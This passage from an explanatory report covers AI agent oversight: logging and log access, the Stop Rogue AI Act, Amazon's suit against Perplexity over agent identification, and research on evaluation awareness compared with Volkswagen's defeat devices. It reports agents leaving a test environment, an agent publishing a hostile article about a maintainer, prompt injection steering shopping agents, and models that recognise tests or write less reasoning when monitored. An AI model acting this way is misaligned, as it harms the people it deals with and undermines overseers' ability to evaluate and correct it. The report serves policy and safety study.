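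In the AI Agent Index, 12 of the 30 agents had little or no usage monitoring. Claude Code's automatic check misses 11% of risky actions, close to the 10% in the example above. But that check screens individual actions before they happen, so its miss rate is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would notice misconduct spread over a long task.

### What a log contains and how long it lasts

Activity can be monitored without being logged. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging filter that deletes an abusive message but keeps no copy of the conversation. When they wrote, some cloud companies offered business customers language models without logging inputs or outputs, but still checked for abuse as it happened. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Without logs, however, investigators have no record to examine if nobody recognises a harmful action at the time.

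A full log would record each tool the agent used, what the tool returned, the agent's reasoning, its criticism of its own work and every change to its memory. It could also include the agent's running time and the computing power it used. According to Chan's summary of the paper, records of memory and reasoning help explain why an agent failed at a long task, and records of tool use help trace its effects on other people.

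Companies that provide tools can also keep their own logs. If an agent orders the wrong medicine from an online pharmacy, the deployer's log might show that it misread the prescription, while the pharmacy's log would show whether the parcel had left the warehouse. Investigators can also compare the two logs if an agent alters one of them.

How long these records should be kept depends on how long the harm takes to become visible. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that hires staff for a company year after year. It screens CVs, interviews candidates, makes the final decision and assesses how the new employees perform. A bias in its judgment could become entrenched before anyone noticed, and the worst effects might show up only across many companies. The logs may therefore need to outlast the agent. If the company replaces it with a new agent that inherits its memory, investigators may have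 to combine both agents' records.

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short to detect discrimination. Suppose a hiring agent shortlists 10% of men and 7% of women with the same qualifications. An analyst would need about 1,350 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex a month would reach that number after 13 or 14 months. Monthly counts of applicants and shortlisted candidates would be enough to spot the gap, and far less intrusive than storing every CV. Finding out why the agent preferred men would still require detailed logs, so a sensible rule could require employers to keep the counts for a long period and the full records for a shorter one.

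### Who may read the records

As people hand more of their affairs to agents, an agent's log becomes a record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people, because one company handles everything they do. A government could demand that company's logs for surveillance, and the company could sell the information. Businesses also worry about their trade secrets, which end up in the log when an agent works on a product design or a takeover bid.

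The paper proposes giving each party the least access that serves its purpose. Access can vary in detail, from totals to records without names to records that identify the user. It can also vary in quantity, from every record, to those that match an approved search, to particular records available only for a compelling reason. A statistics office counting the agents that make payments needs only totals. A researcher studying malfunctions could often work without names. An investigator tracing a fraud needs to know who the user was, and an independent adjudicator could approve the request first. Regulators sometimes collect identities routinely. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises American derivatives markets, collects the identities of traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

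Developers already publish some aggregate figures of this kind. Anthropic, for example, estimated that 73% of its sampled tool calls had a person involved somewhere, and the published figure did not reveal any customer's task.

Even a published total can reveal something about a particular firm, for example if the total rises by one on the day the firm signs up. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published figure. In a common version, the noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives more protection. Adding or removing one run then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. Protecting a user with many runs requires more noise.

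Such noise would hardly affect a count of 40,000 large payments, but it would obscure a count of ten cases of serious misconduct. With *ε* = 1 the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, so the ten cases would still show, but one run could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7. Private statistics are therefore suited to describing ordinary use, while for rare and serious events a regulator would do better to require a report on each case.

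Privacy is a weaker objection when the person reading the log is the user. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill introduced by Democratic Senator Mark Warner on 21 July 2026, would give users that access when an agent acts for them on a large online platform. According to DLA Piper's (2026) description of the draft bill, agents and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and make them available to the user. These records would show users the steps an agent took without asking, which would fill one of the largest gaps in what they can see.

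Full logging is easiest to justify where an agent moves large sums, makes decisions about other people or handles dangerous materials. The log of an agent that manages someone's diary could reveal an illness or an affair, and would seldom help investigate a serious harm. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest giving business uses priority over personal ones.

### Agents that users run themselves

These measures rely on a company that runs the agent for its users. But people can also download a model, add a scaffold and run the agent on their own computer or a rented server. No provider then holds the inputs and outputs. The user decides whether to keep a log, and someone who intends harm will not keep one. A user can also combine models from several companies, none of which sees enough to recognise the whole agent.

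In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected companies to run a substantial share of agents, because the most capable models were available only through those companies. That reasoning weakens as downloadable models improve. A commentator quoted in Computer Weekly sees a case for a proposed American "kill switch" for AI, but warns that malicious users could turn to open or foreign copies that "no US order can reach".

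Companies that rent out computing power could fill part of the gap. They can see when a customer uses an unusually large amount, and could ask whether the customer is running agents and how it monitors them. This might reveal thousands of agents in a data centre, but not a single agent on a laptop. It would also give a few large companies a reason to examine their customers' work. Because so much of the economy depends on those companies, Chan and colleagues think that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

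Banks and websites could instead refuse to serve an agent unless it carried an identifier from a trusted deployer. Some agents would get around this by using the ordinary web page as a person does. The rule could also strengthen the largest AI companies, because agents from anyone else would lose access to useful services. A user who needed an agent in a language the approved companies served badly might have no good alternative.

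To avoid this, Chan and colleagues suggest a body similar to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. It could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents, so they would not have to go through a large company. An identifier would not prove that its holder kept honest logs, though. Another possibility is to leave access open but let courts consider good monitoring and logging when an agent causes harm. That would give careful users a reason to keep records, but would do little about users whom nobody can trace.

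### The Stop Rogue AI Act

An organisation can also search its own network for agents, whoever runs them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a US House bill sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, takes this approach. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, dates the bill's introduction to 9 September. It states that employees start agents, outside vendors embed them in software, and most organisations cannot reliably tell how many are running or what they can reach.

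The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, to write standards and guidance on four tasks:

- finding every agent on an organisation's systems and keeping a continuous inventory;
- verifying who built and who operates each agent, with evidence beyond the vendor's word;
- monitoring agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside their approved limits;
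- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that NIST would have one year from enactment to produce the standards, which should cover tamper-proof logs. Neither description specifies a detection rate, a retention period or who may read the logs, so NIST would have to decide how far to address them.

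Compliance would be voluntary for most organisations. According to Gottheimer's office, the bill requires federal agencies and their contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Axios describes the rule for contractors more cautiously, as a push for companies bidding for new federal work to meet the standards. Gottheimer overstates the bill's reach when he says, in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", since a private company with no federal contracts could ignore the standards. The standards might still spread, because a supplier that builds these controls for the government may find it cheaper to give them to all its customers.

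Through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, NIST already produces voluntary guidelines, supports open protocols for agents and invests in research. The bill would add a deadline, a list of required topics and the government's purchasing power.

Finding agents may be the hardest of the four tasks. An agent that works through an employee's browser, with the employee's password, can look just like the employee. An employer could install detection software on every work computer, but the software would also monitor staff. The employer still could not detect agents on private computers until they connected to the organisation's systems.

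An inventory would have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. OpenAI already knew that it was running the agents, and an inventory at Hugging Face would not have included an intruder's agents. Monitoring for unusual behaviour and a quick way to cut off access would have been more useful. At OpenAI, these measures could have stopped the agents from leaving their test environment, and at Hugging Face they could have limited what the agents did once inside.

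The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security software or internet services, and two AI policy groups. Infoblox, which sells products for managing the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, particularly welcomes standards for finding agents through that system. A directory of agents could help organisations recognise those whose operators chose to list them, but NIST would need another method for the rest.

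The bill had only been introduced when IANS reported on it on 21 September, and Axios notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when the Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it became law before then, NIST could take until late 2027 or early 2028 to finish the standards.

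## Whether agents must identify themselves: Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Employers can look for agents by inspecting their own computers, but shops cannot inspect the computers of customers who send agents to buy things. Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, which has a built-in agent. The case led to the first US federal appeals court ruling on how hacking law applies to AI agents, but no court has yet decided whether an agent must identify itself.

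### What Comet did on Amazon

A customer who is logged in to Amazon can ask Comet's assistant to find a product and buy it. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions that the browser follows to navigate the site. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own computer, under the customer's own login.

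Browsers also send each website a short text naming themselves, called a user-agent string. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October (Kaba, 2025), accused Perplexity of disguising its agent. According to the letter, Perplexity was buying goods for its subscribers in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet shopping there and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after the block.

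Amazon sued on 4 November in the federal court for Northern California. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the claims relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, and a similar California statute. Amazon asked the court to bar Perplexity's agents from its store and to order the company to destroy the data it had collected and list every Amazon account that Comet had entered. Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000.

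Perplexity replied the same day in a blog post, which Sneos (2025) reposted. The post argued that the assistant visits a website with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and that companies may not discriminate against users because of the AI they choose. It added that an assistant has to be "indistinguishable from you" to protect the user's privacy.

The permission argument is stronger than the privacy argument. Customers may look at their own orders, and it is hard to see why they should need Amazon's consent to have software read the page for them. But a right to use an assistant does not include a right to hide its use. The privacy argument is weak when the customer is logged in, because Amazon already has the customer's name, address and card. It would be stronger for someone reading about an illness on a website that requires no account.

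### Who enters Amazon's computers

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the ruling relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had sent messages through its users' Facebook accounts and continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the appeals court held that this violated the CFAA. Chesney's order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

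On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith, writing for three judges, reasoned that "whoever" means a person or an organisation, so the assistant, which is a tool, cannot break this law. The remaining question was whether Perplexity used the tool to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's system with the assistant's help. They therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorised. Smith did not treat *Power Ventures* as settling who accesses the computers, because in that case the same court had only assumed that the company accessed Facebook's.

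The judges' second reason was that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI assistant.

Amazon's lawyer had argued at the hearing that the user could not be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping would stop if somebody cut the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, replies that Perplexity could put a less powerful model on the user's own computer. The agent would then work without any connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would probably object just as much. The post also describes a company that uses the browsers on its customers' computers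 to send requests that no customer asked for. A request's coming from a user's computer is therefore weak evidence that the user directed it. Smith left open what would follow if Perplexity controlled the assistant so closely that it was effectively entering Amazon's servers itself.

The outcome therefore depended heavily on where the browser runs. If a developer ran the browser on its own servers, those servers would contact the shop directly, and a court might reach a different result even though the customer had typed the same request. In *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and other companies' sites. Developers thus have a legal reason to prefer a design that avoids these connections, although that design makes an agent neither safer nor more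 open about what it is.

Amazon also failed to persuade the judges that it would suffer serious harm without an injunction. It argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this too abstract, since users had chosen the assistant themselves. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

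### From hacking law to contract law

In a footnote, Smith pointed out that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and customers accept those conditions when they use the store. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misdescribing to the appeals court how its servers interact with the store. The August ruling applied only to the facts then before the judges, so the hacking claim could revive if Amazon proves this accusation.

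A contract claim raises a different difficulty, because the people who most clearly agreed to Amazon's conditions are its customers, whom Amazon is unlikely to want to sue. It could try to show that Perplexity is also bound by the conditions, or that Perplexity caused customers to break them. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments on the dilemma of enforcing such terms in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). If courts enforce them strictly, ordinary people could get into legal trouble for failing to check the rules of every website they visit. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website operators need to be able to turn away hostile visitors.

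Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse cannot see users' passwords. The block shows that Amazon can recognise at least some agents that do not identify themselves. But by Amazon's own account, its earlier block on Comet lasted less than a day, so it may not be able to recognise such an agent for long once the developer tries to avoid detection.

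### Three ways for an agent to identify itself

The user-agent string at the centre of the dispute is the simplest way for an agent to identify itself, and the least reliable. Chrome's own string contains the names Mozilla and Safari. Educated Guesswork explains that browsers do this because many websites switch off features for browsers they do not recognise. Vivaldi and Brave, two browsers built on the same open-source code as Chrome and Comet, often send Chrome's string as well. Comet's string was therefore fairly normal for a browser, which weakens the accusation of deceit. But browser makers copy Chrome's string so that pages display properly, which does not explain why Perplexity would refuse to identify the agent when Amazon asked.

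A developer can instead sign an agent's requests cryptographically, so that a website can check where they come from. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that ChatGPT Agent does this with a proposed open standard called Web Bot Auth. The most demanding method is a credential that links the agent to an accountable person, similar to the fuller agent identifier that Chan and colleagues proposed. A bank, a government office or a specialised company checks the person's identity and signs a statement that a particular agent acts for them.

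| Method | What it proves | What it fails to prove | How to fake or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser label | Only what the software's developer chose to write | Whether the label is true | Copy another program's label |
| Signed request | That somebody with a particular secret key signed it | Who the user is, and whether they wanted this action | Steal the key, or send unsigned requests that look like a person's |
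| Credential tied to a person | That an issuer linked the agent to somebody it had checked | Whether that person approved this action | Borrow, buy or steal a credential, register a front man, or leave it out |

An agent can get around all three methods by not identifying itself and using the website as a person would. To prevent this, a website has to refuse all visitors without identification, including people, or look for signs of automation. Cloudflare reports that its software, which it sells, recognised all the undeclared visits it observed from Perplexity's crawlers, programs that collect web pages. However, that count would not include visits the software failed to recognise. Crawlers are also easier to spot than an agent working inside a customer's own browser.

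### One purchase with a signed request

Suppose a customer asks an agent running on its developer's servers to buy a printer cartridge for no more than $40. The developer has already created two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key, at its own web address.

The agent finds a cartridge for $34. Before it sends the order, the developer's software adds a short note containing the shop's address, the time, an expiry time one minute later, a random number and the location of the public key. The software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the note. The shop fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has altered a single character of the note, and nobody can realistically produce a valid signature without the private key. The shop also rejects the request if the note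 has expired or the random number has appeared before, which stops a thief from resending a recorded request.

The shop now knows which developer's key signed the request and can apply its rules for that developer. It might let the agent search freely but ask the customer to confirm the payment. If the agent starts placing hundreds of orders, the shop can contact the developer and block the key.

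The signature does not show that the customer wanted a cartridge. If hidden text on the product page causes the agent to order a $400 printer, the developer's software will sign that order too, and the check will succeed. To prevent this, the customer's phone could sign a separate statement that the agent may spend up to $40 at this shop today. The shop or the card company would then reject the printer order. The signature also protects only the contents of the note, which in this example include the shop's address but not the order, so neither side could use it later to prove what the agent had bought.

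Signing is harder for a browser like Comet, which runs on the customer's computer. If every copy contained the same private key, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign requests from other software. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, or give each copy its own short-lived key. Either would involve the company more directly in each visit, and Amazon might then argue that Perplexity has the kind of control that Smith left for another case. Protecting developers from that argument would remove one reason not to sign.

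### An agent whose owner nobody knew

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. In February 2026, an agent published a hostile article about Shambaugh after he rejected the changes it had submitted.

A label would have helped Shambaugh very little, because he already knew he was dealing with an agent. He did not know who was running it, so he could not ask that person to take the article down or switch the agent off, and he had nobody to sue. Without a credential or log, outsiders could not check the account of the anonymous person who later claimed to own the agent. The agent might have chosen the attack itself, or a person might have ordered it and blamed the software.

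A signed request would also have been of limited use. People who run their own agents can create their own keys, and a signature from such a key shows only that the same agent has returned. A project could then ban that agent, but its owner could make a new key in seconds. A credential tied to a person would have been more useful, since the platform hosting the project could have contacted the owner or suspended all of the owner's agents.

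A rule that made every contributor prove their identity, in order to keep out anonymous agents, would also exclude the many people who contribute to open-source software under pseudonyms. Some of them have good reasons, such as an employer or a government that would disapprove. As a compromise, the issuer could know the owner's name but give the project only a pseudonym, and reveal the name if a court orders it. The issuer would then hold a list of names that hackers and governments would want to see. It would make sense to require this link to an owner for agents that publish, make payments or change other people's software, but not for agents that only read public pages.

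A single incident does not show how often agents do this, but it reveals a gap in the EU's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Someone who has been told can still have nobody to hold responsible.

### What a website does with the information

Amazon has legitimate reasons to want to recognise agents. PPC Land notes that Amazon's advertisers pay for views by people, so Amazon has to filter out views by software before it bills them. Security researchers have repeatedly tricked Comet with prompt injections, and a shop that knew an agent was visiting could ask for an extra confirmation before a large order.

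But the same information lets a website exclude the agent. According to Smith's opinion, the user-agent string would allow Amazon to block the assistant, which gives Perplexity a commercial reason not to send it. Amazon has an interest in blocking agents, too. It earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and an agent can ignore every sponsored product on the page. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes one of Amazon's own agents, Buy For Me, which purchases goods from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file to turn away automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

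Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes Perplexity's reply that user agents are "agents of the user". Amazon's comparison fits Perplexity's earlier service, which bought goods through accounts that Perplexity managed, better than it fits Comet, whose customers have their own Amazon accounts and receive their goods from Amazon. A small shop that refuses agents does little harm to competition, since customers can go elsewhere. But if the largest online shop admits only its own agent and those of its partners, customers may choose their agent for where it can shop rather than how well it serves them.

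Identifying an agent can also leave its user worse off. A dishonest seller who knew a visitor was an agent could show it a higher price, or a page with hidden instructions that no human customer would see and report. A regulator could check for this by comparing the same page with and without an agent's label, but it would have to do so without warning the seller.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act tries to resolve this conflict by giving agents something in return for identifying themselves. Under a draft Warner released in June 2026, a month before introducing the bill, large platforms would have to admit approved agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, would set standards for agents that act for people on those platforms and would keep a registry. Independent bodies would vet the companies that provide the agents. Each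 agent would need a link to a human operator, and users could revoke its permissions. The bill would also give users a record of what their agents did. Like the Stop Rogue AI Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would give each side in the Comet dispute part of what it wants. Perplexity would have to pass the vetting and identify its agent, and Amazon could no longer reject the agent merely for competing with its own. Much would depend on the exceptions to that ban. Amazon would need to be able to suspend an approved agent that attackers had taken over, but if it alone decided what counted as a security risk, it could use that power to exclude rivals. A sensible rule would let the platform suspend an agent at once and then require it to justify the decision to the FTC within a few days.

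The vetting could also restrict competition. A large company can easily pay for an examination and repeat it whenever it changes the model, but a start-up may struggle to, and someone who runs an agent at home for their own shopping might not be able to afford it. Lower fees and a simpler process for agents that serve a single person would help. The duty to admit agents would not have forced matplotlib to accept one, since a volunteer software project is not a large platform. The registry would have identified that agent's owner only if the site where it worked had refused unregistered agents.

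The draft would also require an agent to serve its user. This would hold software to the same duty of loyalty as a human agent, and would rule out the commission-driven choices that worried Kolt. A platform's own agent could break this rule if it promoted sponsored products over better or cheaper ones.

Users would seldom notice a breach, but an inspector could test for one by giving the agent the same shopping task many times, with and without a commission on one product. If the commission led the agent to choose that product 60% of the time instead of 50%, about 390 trials under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The inspector would need the developer's cooperation to switch the commission on and off, and could stop each trial before payment.

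An agent can be loyal to its owner and harm other people. If the agent that attacked Shambaugh was trying to get its owner's code accepted, it was serving its owner, at least as it interpreted the task. A duty of loyalty would therefore need limits that protect the people an agent deals with, much as a lawyer's duty to a client does not permit threatening a witness.

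## Software that behaves differently under test: Volkswagen's engines and AI models

An inspector who gives an agent a hundred shopping tasks learns how it shops during an inspection, but the agent may shop differently for customers. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars met legal pollution limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road, because the engine software recognised the test. AI models can often recognise tests too, although nobody programmed them to.

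### How the cars passed

Before a new car went on sale, testers measured its exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a stand on which the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a speed prescribed for each second of the test. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators publish these details so that any laboratory can repeat the test, and manufacturers therefore know them too.

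A computer in the engine reads dozens of sensors and adjusts the fuel, air and exhaust. Volkswagen's software used measurements such as time and distance to work out whether the car was being tested. If it was, the pollution controls worked fully; otherwise, the software turned some of them down. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

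Volkswagen had a practical reason to cheat. Recirculating exhaust through a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000.

Approval testing missed the software because testers measured tailpipe emissions and did not examine the program that controlled them. Repeating the same test would have produced the same clean result.

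### Measurements on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted portable equipment to three cars. Their 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on most routes, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested in a laboratory on a dynamometer. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

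Tests on three cars could not establish whether the high emissions were due to a fault or deliberate deception. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator varied its tests and continued to find high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. The first accusation by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

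Nobody had to read the software to discover the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The European Union has since required new cars to pass a road test with portable measuring equipment before approval. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, to allow for measurement error and harder driving. That was still far less than Volkswagen's cars had emitted.

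### Reading the engine software

Contag and colleagues examined firmware images, which are copies of the complete software in an engine's computer, to find out how the deception worked. Bosch built the computer and wrote its program, and carmakers adapted the program to each car by setting numerical values. The researchers reverse-engineered the program by hand with the help of Bosch's technical documents. These came from websites for car enthusiasts who modify their engines, so the researchers could not be certain that they were authentic. After they identified the code that recognised the test, they wrote a tool called CurveDiff to search other images for the same structure and extract the settings.

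*How they did it* (2017) analysed 926 software images, covering eight years and more than a dozen car models, and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them. A blog summary with the same title adds that 333 of the 406 had at least one active profile and that the test detection affected exhaust recirculation in at least 268. One version for the Passat recognised the test in a more refined way. It was released in December 2014, when regulators were already asking Volkswagen for explanations.

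The 406 images are 44% of the sample, but the share of cars that cheated may be different because some versions ran in many more cars than others. The tool was built to find a known design, and finding a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X took separate work by hand.

Carmakers enabled the cheating code in Bosch's program by entering particular values, according to UC San Diego's announcement of the study, so an inspector could not have identified the cars that cheated by reading the program alone. Many AI agents also combine work from several companies, and an inspector who sees only one company's part may miss the combination that causes harm.

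### Legal obstacles

Copyright law made this kind of research risky. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted software, even in a car they own. When researchers and owners sought an exemption in 2015, the EPA opposed it, fearing that owners would tamper with their emission controls. Two months later, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. That October, the Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions, allowed good-faith security research on vehicles but delayed the exemption by a year.

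Researchers can also face a lawsuit over what they publish. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to stop three academics from publishing a weakness in a chip that protects cars from theft. Their paper appeared two years later, with one sentence removed.

An exemption from copyright law would help research on AI less than research on car software. A car's owner has a copy of the engine software in the car, but most leading AI models run on their developers' servers, and customers receive only the answers. Outsiders can examine the model itself only if the developer grants access or a law requires it.

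### How well models recognise tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, which produce very different numbers. The simplest is to show a model a record of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 records from 61 sources. They reported the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks.

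*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

They also found that every model tended to judge records written by Claude to be from real use, and that differences between the models that wrote the records accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A study that mixes records from several companies can therefore partly measure writing style. Li and colleagues corrected for this, but their results still show only what a model can do when asked, and a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

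Evaluators read the reasoning that a model writes while it works to find out how often it raises, unprompted, the possibility that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend.

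凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

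A model's written reasoning gives only a minimum count of how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness. Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal signals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method reported in the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigating model with access to those signals reviews each record of an automated audit, and a second model scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

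The 43% and the 96% are compatible because a model can identify a situation as a possible test and still act the same way. Such a case would count towards the institute's figure but not Anthropic's.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure.

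### Why there is no line of code to find

Volkswagen's software contained a condition that somebody had written, and Contag and colleagues could read it and its effect on the engine. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted in training, and it can learn to distinguish tests from real use without any programmer deciding that it should. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Li and colleagues summarise it, the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the evidence, cites a similar steady rise in Claude Opus 4.5 during reinforcement learning.

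One plausible explanation is that training consists largely of artificial tasks with a grader. A model that works out what the grader scores highly may earn more reward, so training can strengthen this habit without any developer intending it.

Researchers can still find traces of the difference between tests and ordinary use inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier, trained on internal signals, that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Such a classifier is a much weaker tool than CurveDiff, because it shows that the model contains information about the difference but not whether the model uses that information or for what purpose. It may also respond to some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their layout.

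The last possibility is serious for small models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models rely mostly on a prompt's resemblance to a familiar benchmark, while the larger models in the study began to respond to the situation described. An inspector could disguise a test's format fairly easily, but inventing a convincing situation takes much more work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

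### What awareness does to conduct

A model that recognises a test may behave better, worse or no differently. A developer can find out which by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as the engineers from West Virginia did with cars. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made this comparison for six models at OpenAI, looking at how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the middle of long tasks.

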